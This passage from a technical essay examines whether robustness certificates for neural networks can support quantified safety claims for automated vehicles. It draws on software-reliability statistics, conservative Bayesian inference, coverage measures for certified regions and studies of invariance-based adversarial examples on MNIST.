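They consider the approach of Reluplex promising for functions that engineers could also have specified and programmed by hand. Their objection concerns perception, where they see no specification that anyone could formalize and prove.

The point about future inputs is decisive against adding up certified regions but weaker against sampling, since a random sample supports conclusions about images outside the sample. But those conclusions concern tiny changes to an image, and failing under such changes is only one way a network can fail. Ghalan and colleagues add that a larger radius would not help. A ball large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images no camera could produce, and they conclude that a bound on such a set is no guide to the disturbances a car meets on the road.

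Khlaaf and Ryan also examined the ordinary code around a network. In the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, they found unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. A certificate for the intended weights would then not apply to the network that is running.

Other safety work, such as the largely qualitative tyre-noise safety case by Burton and colleagues, gives no risk figure but does not reject certificates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics standard, apparently DO-178C, that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as software structure or defect detection rates, because the available methods did not deserve confidence. The percentage of queries proved is a similar measure.

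### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

This caution goes back to two papers from 1993 about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Even that test would be poor at distinguishing good systems from bad ones.

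If the computer handles ten inputs a second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Running the tests faster than real time helps only when inputs are rare. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but a flight controller would need over a million years.

Engineers often try to get around this by combining several unreliable parts. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version errs once in a million runs, and the computer takes a majority vote every second. If the versions err independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions made far more errors in common than they would have if their errors were independent. Showing that shared errors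 are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing directly that the system is reliable. The same difficulty arises in cars that combine a camera with other sensors, since a scene that is hard for one sensor may also be hard for the others.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate as a quantity about which an observer holds beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

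$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Such targets are not absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Ashmore (2014) partly disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers need such figures to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that they can obtain them in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

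### 6.6 billion test kilometres

The automotive version of the argument uses accident statistics. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where demonstrating an improvement at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. The zero-failure rule requires only about 2 billion, but it allows no fatal accidents. The longer distance presumably allows a few. A vehicle no better than existing traffic would have ten fatal accidents on average over 6.62 billion kilometres, and four or fewer would count as an improvement at 5% significance. A vehicle with half the accident rate would have four or fewer only about 44% of the time, so it would be more likely to fail the test than to pass it.

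*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches this rate takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when the paper was written. Changes to the vehicle add to the difficulty, because test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. According to Ghalan and colleagues, Koopman and Wagner argued in 2018 that testing whole vehicles cannot by itself provide the confidence needed for deployment.

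### Whether proof escapes the argument

None of these test durations apply to a proof, because it doesn't rely on sampling. Littlewood and Strigini considered using proof instead of testing and saw two obstacles. The first is that proofs can contain errors, and if one does, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce this problem. The second, more fundamental obstacle is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

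For a certificate, the description includes the verifier's arithmetic, the label assumed for the region and the set of images the region contains. Suppose engineers believe with confidence c₀ that all these premises hold, and that the failure rate λ is then at most u. If a premise is false, they know only that λ is at most 1. Their expected failure rate therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\ \le\ c_0\,u+(1-c_0)$$

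Even if perfect proofs cover the entire domain (u = 0), a one-in-a-thousand chance that a premise is false makes the bound on the risk 10⁻³. That is a million times the 10⁻⁹ common in aviation, though engineers can lower the bound if they know that a false premise would cause few failures.

Experience with earlier proofs reduces the doubt about a new one only slowly. By a rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed in all n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A hundred sound verifications would therefore leave a doubt of about 1%. The doubt can't be set to zero, because in 2025 some verifiers "proved" properties that had planted counterexamples.

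The objection is weakest for small functions. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. The complete sweep of an advisory table on the flight hardware is arguably one. It settles whether the network matches the table, but not whether the table prevents collisions. For large systems, Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could show whether formal verification or redundancy gives the lower failure rate, so the choice between them must rest on "either extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning".

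### Proof as a starting belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is the main attempt to make proofs count towards a figure despite these doubts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it for conventional software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Zhao, Banks and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few engineers could justify one, and the result depends heavily on the prior when tests show no failures. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that λ is below some level, and then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that belief.

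Robustness proofs supply the partial belief in a one-dimensional example. The inputs lie on a line, and a verifier certifies stretches of it around several test points. If inputs are spread evenly and the certified answers are right, λ is at most the uncovered share u of the line. Zhao, Banks and colleagues put the possibility that the verifier is faulty, or that neighbouring inputs have different true labels, into the doubt 1 − c₀. This gives

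$$\Pr(\lambda\le u)=c_0$$

The engineers then test the network on n independent inputs from the operational profile and see no error. They want to know how confident they may be that λ ≤ p. According to a theorem of Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the lowest confidence compatible with their belief is

$$c=\frac{c_0(1-u)^n}{c_0(1-u)^n+(1-c_0)(1-p)^n}\quad\text{if }p>u$$

and zero if p ≤ u. The least favourable distribution puts the whole confidence c₀ on λ = u, the highest rate it allows. It puts all the doubt just above p, because a network that barely misses the target is the hardest to expose by testing. Bayes' theorem then gives the formula. If p is below u, the favourable belief itself may sit on a failure rate that is too high, so no test can help.

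Take a small controller whose certified regions receive all but one in 100,000 inputs, so that u = 10⁻⁵, and engineers who are 90% confident in the premises. They want 95% confidence that λ is at most 10⁻⁴. They start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1. Each error-free test multiplies the odds by (1 − u)/(1 − p), or about 1.00009, so they need

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(19/9)}{10^{-4}-10^{-5}}\approx 8{,}300$$

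tests. The zero-failure rule asks for 29,956. The two 95% figures mean different things, since here the number is a degree of belief about this network and there it describes how often a test procedure gives a true limit.

### How far the result depends on the prior

The table gives the number of error-free tests for the same claim under other starting beliefs.

| Prior confidence c₀ | u = 0.00001 | u = 0.00005 | u = 0.00009 |
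|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 | 102,800 | 514,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 58,900 | 294,400 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 14,900 | 74,700 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of tests needed ranges from half a million to none, entirely because of what the engineers believed before testing. In the first column, the proofs save tests only if confidence in the premises exceeds about 56%. At 95%, the engineers already have the confidence they set out to show, so the tests add nothing essential. Littlewood and Strigini had predicted that combining evidence in this way would help, but not dramatically.

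The road example of Zhao, Salako and colleagues follows the same pattern. With 90% prior confidence that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, showing that it is at least as safe as a human driver takes 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. They suggest that the higher confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems. The second source is hard to imagine because, by the rule for repeated successes, 90% confidence requires eight earlier systems that were all a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing this for just one would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles.

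To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the vehicle with the strong prior needs about 186 million miles if no fatality occurs, but 3.88 billion if one does. Under the prior that is least favourable after a death, a good vehicle would be almost perfect, so the death counts heavily against the vehicle. The size of this effect depends on the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, which is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the example. At 10⁻¹², the requirement would drop to about 2.2 billion miles. This parameter has no effect on the result if no fatality occurs.

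The method can also carry evidence from one software version to the next. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because that confidence is weaker evidence than the original belief in the goal.

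All these results assume independent tests. Zhao, Banks and colleagues reported a belief that dependence between tests matters little when failures are rare, and asked for further study. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that later work showed small departures from independence can have a significant impact. They also stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. For example, the least favourable prior for a limit on λ may give too optimistic a probability of surviving the next thousand inputs.

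The most serious limitation for camera images is the condition p > u. The certified stretches cover much of the line in the one-dimensional example, but balls around test photographs cover almost none of the domain. This puts u close to 1, and the theorem then supports no useful claim, however many error-free miles follow. Zhao, Banks and colleagues present their framework as a supplement to other safety arguments, and they agree with Koopman, Kane and Black that a credible case needs several kinds of evidence.

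### Where the four views part

The certificates' coverage determines u, the part of the domain left unproved. A proof for the whole domain requires u = 0 or a fallback for the remaining inputs. Dong and colleagues use estimates for the unproved cells, and sampling doesn't need coverage. Khlaaf and Ryan would say that nobody can determine u for camera inputs, because nobody can list the points that the certified regions would have to surround.

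Disagreement about whether the certified answer is right affects c₀. An aircraft's advisory table supplies the right answer everywhere, whereas the Liverpool method mostly relies on the classifier's own vote. Sampling requires a correct label only for each image tested. If perception has no formal specification, confidence in the labels of whole regions is a matter of judgement.

A proof that covers every input in the domain holds for any input distribution, but estimates based on weighted cells or sampling depend on that distribution. Road testing does too, so it has no advantage over certificates in this respect. For example, kilometres driven in summer are weak evidence about safety the following winter.

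## How much of the domain certified regions cover

In the Bayesian calculation, proofs could help only if the share of the domain they left unproved was smaller than the target failure rate. That share depends on how one measures it. If a controller's only input is the car's speed, from 0 to 60 metres per second, and a verifier has proved it correct from 0 to 20, the proof covers a third of the input range. In a city where 99% of readings are below 20 metres per second, it covers 99% of the inputs the car meets. If the ODD specification lists city streets, country roads and motorways, the proof covers some readings on each, so a checklist of road types would show 100% coverage.

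Let U again be the union of the certified regions and D the set of all inputs the network could receive. Volume coverage is the ratio of their sizes:

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(U)}{\mathrm{vol}(D)}$$

Probability coverage, Op(U), is the chance that the next input in use falls inside a certified region. Attribute coverage is the share of listed driving conditions, such as kinds of weather, road and light, with at least one certificate. The limit λ ≤ 1 − Op(U) depends only on probability coverage.

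### Share of volume

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, D is a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. A ball of radius 8/255, a common choice for such images, is 16/255 wide in every dimension, so it fills

$$\left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072}\approx 10^{-3694}$$

of the cube. A million certificates that do not overlap would bring the share to 10⁻³⁶⁸⁸. Yet a single ball can contain up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images with whole-number colour values.

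Almost all of the input cube is noise that no camera produces, so the tiny share of its volume that certified regions cover is a poor argument against certificates. If real images filled only 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, proofs could cover all of them and still cover almost none of its volume.

Proofs can also cover a lot of volume without covering any real images. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier that provably has low confidence near noise. For each dataset, the researchers certified large balls around 200 images of random noise. With ten classes, the classifier's confidence stays below 11% throughout each ball. None of the balls contained a training or test image. Such certificates are useful for ruling out confident answers to some meaningless inputs, but they give no guarantee about how the classifier handles road signs.

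### Counting the safe volume of small domains

Volume is a better measure when every point of D is a physically possible state, as is the case for many controllers with a few inputs. The problem is then to find what share of the domain is safe, a counting problem that Marzari and colleagues call #DNN-Verification. An exact method splits the domain as in the aircraft proofs, but continues until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volume of the safe pieces.

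The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so researchers expect no efficient exact method. Even for networks with only two inputs, the exact count took hours, whereas ε-ProVe, which uses random sampling, took less than a second.

The robot-steering networks have the most inputs in that comparison, 22. The property concerns situations such as an obstacle straight ahead, in which the network must not choose a certain action. For one network, ε-ProVe found 545 safe boxes covering 64.72% of these situations. Sampling a million random points gave an estimated safe share of 67.59%. So about a third of the domain is unsafe, and the safe regions the method missed make up only about 3% of the domain.

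Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much safe volume ε-ProVe finds. Suppose that the safe set consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the narrowest box the method tries. Its boxes have to line up with a grid, so it may lose up to one grid step on each side, and with d inputs it is sure to find only the fraction

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d}$$

of the safe volume, at the chosen confidence. With k = 20, that is 81% for two inputs but 10% for 22. The robot result, about 96% of the estimated safe volume, is far better than this worst case.

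Preimage approximation starts from the allowed outputs and computes which inputs lead to them. Bound propagation can give a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 over the unit square. This bound is negative near the origin, so it can't prove the property for the whole square, but it does prove it wherever x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, which is 87.5% of the square. Splitting the square and repeating the calculation on each part proves the property for more of it. The property is proven for every point in these regions, which isn't true of ε-ProVe's boxes. The regions' exact volume is hard to compute when there are many inputs, but random sampling can estimate it, and an error in the estimate affects the reported share but not the proofs.

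### Does a fresh image fall inside a stored ball?

For images, the relevant test is to draw new images from the operational profile and count how many lie within ε of a certified stored image. The binomial limits for failure rates also apply to this count. If none of 10,000 new images lies within ε of a certified image, the certified regions cover at most 0.03% of the profile's probability, with 95% confidence.

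Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that the closest two images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart. So if we split the 10,000 test images randomly into halves and put a ball of radius 0.3 around each image in one half, the balls contain no images from the other half. If the images are independent draws, 5,000 certificates at this radius therefore cover at most 0.06% of the probability, with 95% confidence.

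Results for photographs are similar, although the best-known measurements were made to answer a slightly different question. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) studied whether accuracy and robustness conflict by measuring the distance from each test image to the closest training image of a different class. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, the smallest distance was 0.220, seven times the usual radius of 0.031. They took this wide separation as good news, and they prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every image and keeps its answer within a radius r of it.

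The nearest image of *any* class could be closer, but a later study, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), lets us bound how often it is. The study repeated the measurement on five datasets and also tested a classifier that gives each test image the label of its nearest training image. It labels the resulting column "accuracy" but discusses it as an error rate. Error is the only plausible reading, because comparing pixels would hardly label 95% of CIFAR-100's photographs correctly.

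When this classifier mislabels a test image, the nearest training image belongs to another class, so the two images are at least as far apart as the smallest distance between classes. The last column of the table therefore gives an upper bound on the share of test images that lie in balls around the training images, if the radius is below that distance.

| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Nearest training image is of another class | Largest possible share inside the balls |
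|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 21.1% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.114 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.345 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.271 | 78.9% | 21.2% |

Even if a verifier proved the right answer around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at radius 8/255, λ would be at most about 0.82. The true coverage is probably far lower, since the calculation counts every remaining test image as covered. For digits, the column allows almost any value of λ, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured 0.33.

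A developer also cannot close the gaps by enlarging the balls. For 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest ball is centered on an image with a different label, so enlarging it to cover the test image would certify the wrong label for that image.

It is also risky to assume that the network behaves the same way in the gaps as inside the balls. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports that test images are more likely to be vulnerable to attack when their representations in the network are far from those of the training data. For images of digits, scaling and shifting the pixel values was enough to find these "blind spots". They also occurred in networks trained to be provably robust, because that training can only use a limited number of images.

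### How many balls it would take

Storing more images brings the nearest one closer, at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the images can vary. Photographs of a sign may each have thousands of colour values, but if only distance, angle and brightness changed, their intrinsic dimension would be three. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) describes one common estimator, which assumes that the number of data points within a distance ε grows as ε to the power of the intrinsic dimension, and infers this power from the distances between neighbouring images.

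Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to several image datasets. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 colour values. The estimates vary with the number of neighbours used in the calculation. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with a network that had only ten free inputs, and the estimates were around ten.

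These numbers are small enough to explain why networks can learn from a few thousand pictures per class, but they are large for anyone who wants to cover the data with balls. To reduce the typical distance to a stored image from a to ε, one needs about (a/ε)^d times as many images, where d is the intrinsic dimension. For CIFAR-10, take a = 0.22, which is at or below the true distance for 82% of the test images, and ε = 8/255. The ratio is 7, and

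$$7^{13}\approx 10^{11},\qquad 7^{26}\approx 10^{22}$$

A developer would need between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ images instead of 50,000. Certifying even the smaller number would take about 160,000 years on one machine at one millisecond per certificate. The problem is worse for ImageNet, because halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by at least 67 million.

The calculation is rough. The estimator assumes that images are independent draws and that their density is constant near each one, and Pope and colleagues say nobody knows whether this is true of natural images. They estimated the dimension from distances between existing images, but the extrapolation extends to much shorter distances, where the dimension probably rises because a camera adds a little independent noise to every pixel.

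If camera noise has a standard deviation of two steps on the scale from 0 to 255, the largest difference between two photographs of the same motionless scene is typically about 10 steps across 3,072 colour values, and about 14 across the 1.2 million in a modest camera frame. A certificate with a radius of eight steps around one photograph would not cover the other.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model the data as a low-dimensional surface in pixel space and require a classifier to be correct everywhere within distance ε of that surface. This region has as many dimensions as the pixel space, and they show that training on balls around data points can be a very inefficient way to make the classifier correct throughout it.

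If two stored images are ε apart in straight-line distance, the radius-ε balls around them reach only 0.866ε from the surface at the midpoint between them. With 3,000 directions leading away from the surface, the balls cover 0.866³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, of the tube's cross-section there. An image that noise has moved 0.9ε off the surface at that midpoint lies in neither ball, although both stored images are close by. Balls can therefore contain every noise-free image and still miss the images that a camera records.

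### Checklists of driving conditions

Safety engineers usually describe coverage with the attributes in an ODD specification. ISO 34503, the standard for such specifications, groups them under scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, too many to test one by one.

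Combinatorial testing therefore requires less. In pairwise coverage, every combination of values of any two attributes has to occur in at least one test. Each test covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs of values, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a well-chosen set of fewer than 50 is enough. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed measuring training and test data in the same way and called the measure projection coverage. For every choice of k attributes, the data should contain every combination of their values, and engineers can require several examples of the most important combinations.

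Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, turn the idea into a ratio for whole driving scenarios:

$$r=\frac{N_{\text{verified safe}}}{N_{\text{required by the ODD}}}$$

Computing the denominator requires deciding how many neighbouring situations one tested scenario represents. They assume "optimistically" that researchers will agree on this "coverage volume" and build their framework on that assumption. They also note that in some scenarios no system could avoid a collision, for example when an obstacle appears too close, and that developers have to confirm these cases separately.

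Suppose an ODD lists four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three kinds of road, which gives 36 combinations. A developer takes one photograph of a stop sign in each combination and obtains a certificate for each photograph. Attribute coverage is then 100%, even when counted over combinations of all three attributes. But judging by the measurements for digits and photographs, the chance that the next image from the road falls into one of the 36 certified balls is practically zero. A photograph of a second stop sign, or of the same one from a metre further back, would lie outside them.

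The certificates cover little even of the attributes they are listed under. Suppose dense fog changes some pixel by half its range, for instance by turning a dark tree trunk light grey. If the clear image is blended linearly into the foggy one, a certified ball of radius 8/255 around the clear image contains only the first 6% of the blend. The steering proofs by Ghalan and colleagues cover the whole blend, but only at a limited number of camera positions.

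Probability coverage can likewise be high while attribute coverage is low. If 95% of driving takes place in clear daylight, three of the 36 combinations account for 95% of the probability. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues warn that many test miles can mislead when most of them come from the same quiet motorways. A checklist would show that the other 33 combinations, including snow at night, are missing, which is not apparent from the 95% figure.

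An ODD derived from recorded data also does not reflect how often conditions occur. Under the method of Christensen and colleagues, each record of driving conditions becomes the centre of a smooth bump, and a new condition belongs to the ODD if the combined height of the bumps there exceeds a threshold. The method merges records that agree within the resolution of the sensors and documents the number of visits, but this number does not change the shape of the ODD. The shape has an advantage over a list of ranges because it can leave out combinations of conditions that never occur, which a developer might otherwise count as gaps.

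### Coverage in a compressed space

Measuring coverage with a generative model is a compromise between using pixels and using checklists. The autoencoder that Dong and colleagues use for photographs compresses each image into 16 numbers. They argue that an image's label is determined by its features, which the pixels only represent, and that when pixel space is divided into small cells, few of the cells correspond to plausible images. A developer could divide the compressed space into cells, generate an image from each, and count the cells with a certificate.

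Even this space is hard to cover with individual images. Dividing each of the eight numbers used for digits into ten intervals gives 100 million cells, so 70,000 images can occupy at most 0.07% of them. Verifying the generator and the network together, as Katz and colleagues did in their taxiing study, covers whole cells instead of single images, but it works best when the generator has only a few inputs.

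Whatever the method, the resulting percentage depends on the generative model in several ways.

As in the taxiing study, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. A generator with 16 inputs can produce a set of images with at most 16 dimensions. That is near the low end of the range Pope and colleagues estimated for the dimension of CIFAR-10, so the set may leave out much of the real variation. Dong and colleagues add a ball of pixel changes around each generated image, but this extends the proof to a real image only if that image lies inside one of the balls. Developers can measure how far new photographs lie from the generator's images, as Katz and colleagues did for their training images, and should do so separately for each kind of weather.

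The generator's training data must also include all the conditions in the ODD. A generator trained without images of snow typically cannot produce them, so proofs that cover its entire input space can still leave out snowy roads.

Equal volumes in the compressed space may not be equally likely. Autoencoders of this kind usually assume that each number follows a standard normal distribution. Under that assumption, a developer who checks all values within two standard deviations covers about 95% of the probability for each number, but only 47% for all 16 together. Even the 47% holds only if the assumed distribution matches real road conditions.

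### When a coverage figure supports a domain claim

Volume coverage of 100% supports the universal claim, provided that the answers are right and every real input belongs to D. Below 100%, it needs a limit on how unevenly the inputs occur. Suppose that no region of D is more than c times as likely as it would be if inputs were evenly spread. Then

$$1-\mathrm{Op}(U)\ \le\ c\,(1-V)$$

For a small controller, engineers may be able to justify a value such as c = 10 from recorded data. Keeping λ below 10⁻⁴ would then require proofs for all but 0.001% of the volume. For images, c is far too large to be useful. Even if real images were spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ separate balls of radius 8/255, they would be 10³⁵⁹⁴ times as concentrated as evenly spread noise.

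Probability coverage directly limits λ. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.99%, a developer needs 29,956 fresh inputs that all fall inside certified regions. Error-free testing requires the same number, but here the inputs need no labels if the certified answers are known to be right. Such coverage is realistic for a controller with a few bounded inputs, but the distances above rule it out for camera images at today's radii.

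Coverage of a compressed space can support a claim about the images that the generator produces. Extending that claim to real driving requires a measured limit on the distance between real images and generated ones, and certificates whose radius exceeds that limit.

Attribute coverage can determine where to sample, although it does not quantify λ. With 36 combinations of weather, light and road, a developer could draw fresh images from each separately. If the network made no errors on about 66,000 images per combination, or 2.4 million in total, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ in all 36 at once. That limit holds however often each combination occurs, as long as the distribution of images within each combination stays the same.

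## Whether the certified answer is the correct one

A pedestrian detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image would miss every pedestrian, yet a verifier could certify it over its whole input domain in one step. Coverage would be 100% by volume, by probability and by any checklist of driving conditions. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier of this kind as the extreme case, because its output stays the same even when a change to the input should alter the answer.

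The limit λ ≤ 1 − Op(U) assumes that the certified answers are right. Without that assumption it becomes

$$\lambda\ \le\ 1-\mathrm{Op}(U)+q$$

where q is the probability that the next input lies in a certified region and gets a wrong answer there. For the constant detector, Op(U) is 1 and q is the share of images that show a pedestrian. A verifier cannot determine q, because it works only with the network, the region and the property.

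*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls a classifier "constant-in-the-ball" if it is right at the centre and gives the same answer throughout the ball, and "exact-in-the-ball" if it gives the correct answer at every point in the ball. Researchers have studied the second property much less. The first property implies the second only if the correct answer is also the same throughout the ball.

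### Four ways a certified region can be wrong

If the network misclassifies the image at the centre of a certified ball, it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues pointed out. This is the easiest fault to catch, because checking for it requires only one correct label per region.

That label may be wrong. Certified accuracy usually requires every image in the ball to get the label that the dataset gives to the centre, as in De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. If the centre is mislabelled, the whole ball must therefore get the wrong label. Yang and colleagues found conflicting labels for one image in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and for three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet. Such contradictions are rare, but disagreement between labellers is common. According to Zhang and Sun (2024),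 *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, people who relabelled CIFAR-10 did not agree on a single label for over a third of the images.

The correct answer may also change inside the ball. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 8 by 3 pixels, or 72 colour values, and each value differs from the background by 0.15. Erasing the pedestrian changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.15 × √72, or about 1.3. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 1.5 around this image guarantees that the network gives the same answer with and without the pedestrian, so one of the two answers is wrong.

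Finally, the property may leave out what matters for driving. A proof that the label stays "pedestrian" does not establish where the pedestrian is. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres. If the detector draws the box three pixels too short, the distance calculated from the box's height is 55 metres. At 20 metres, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.7 metres. A verifier could check that the edges of the box stay within a tolerance, but someone has to derive that tolerance from the car's speed and the distance, much as Ghalan and colleagues derived a steering tolerance from the width of the lane.

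### Digits that change class inside the ball

Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether the correct answer changes inside the balls that researchers use, and an overlapping team extended the work in Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the correct one. They looked for the reverse, an altered image that people would label differently but the network would not, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. They used an algorithm to search for such images with changes of at most ε per pixel.

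1. Take a test image, such as a 1, and collect training images of classes it could plausibly turn into, here 4 and 7.
2. Make variants of these by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shearing them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. None of this should change which digit they show.
3. Pick the variant closest to the test image.
4. Move every pixel of the test image towards that variant by at most ε.

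One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The table gives the share of images for which they settled on a new label.

| Images | ε | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0% |
| Altered by the algorithm | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by the algorithm | 0.4 | 37% |
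| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

(The 2019 paper gives both 14% and 21% for the algorithm at 0.3. The lower figure requires 70% of the judges to agree, and the higher one appears to count the most common answer.)

Such images exist because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A person can easily see a grey stroke of strength 0.3 on a black background, but a network that in effect rounds every pixel to black or white removes the stroke. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a classifier with such a rounding step is very robust, and that rounding can make a 1 identical to an altered 1 that people read as a 4.

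Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that its developers had certified at ε = 0.4 with a certified accuracy of 87%. On the 100 images from the algorithm, it gave the original label 96 times and agreed with the human judges 63 times. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time. The proof was correct, since the network's answer stayed the same. But if the 50 images are typical, at least three quarters of all test images have a certified ball that contains an image people would label differently.

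Training for robustness seems to make this worse. Among the changed images at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it to none. This comparison used only about 21 images, and in the 2019 paper the ordinary network also scored zero. A later test by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, supports this. Adversarial training reduced a network's agreement with people on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%, while its accuracy under ordinary attacks rose from 0 to 88.9%. Training on both kinds of image at once gave 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under attack, but this worked only with labels from people. Labels from the attack algorithm were so unreliable that retraining the ordinary network on them reduced its accuracy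 on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

### Why no single radius is right

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with human judgement if every image of x's own class is closer to x than every image of any other class. Pixel distances are not aligned, so some images of x's own class lie further from x than ε*(x). For example, an imperceptible change spread over a whole photograph can be as large, in Euclidean distance, as a change that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple.

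A network that is constant only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify more distant images of the same class, while one that is constant beyond ε*(x) is wrong on the nearest image of another class. An aligned distance would remove this trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. This is because, with such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly by picking the nearest example.

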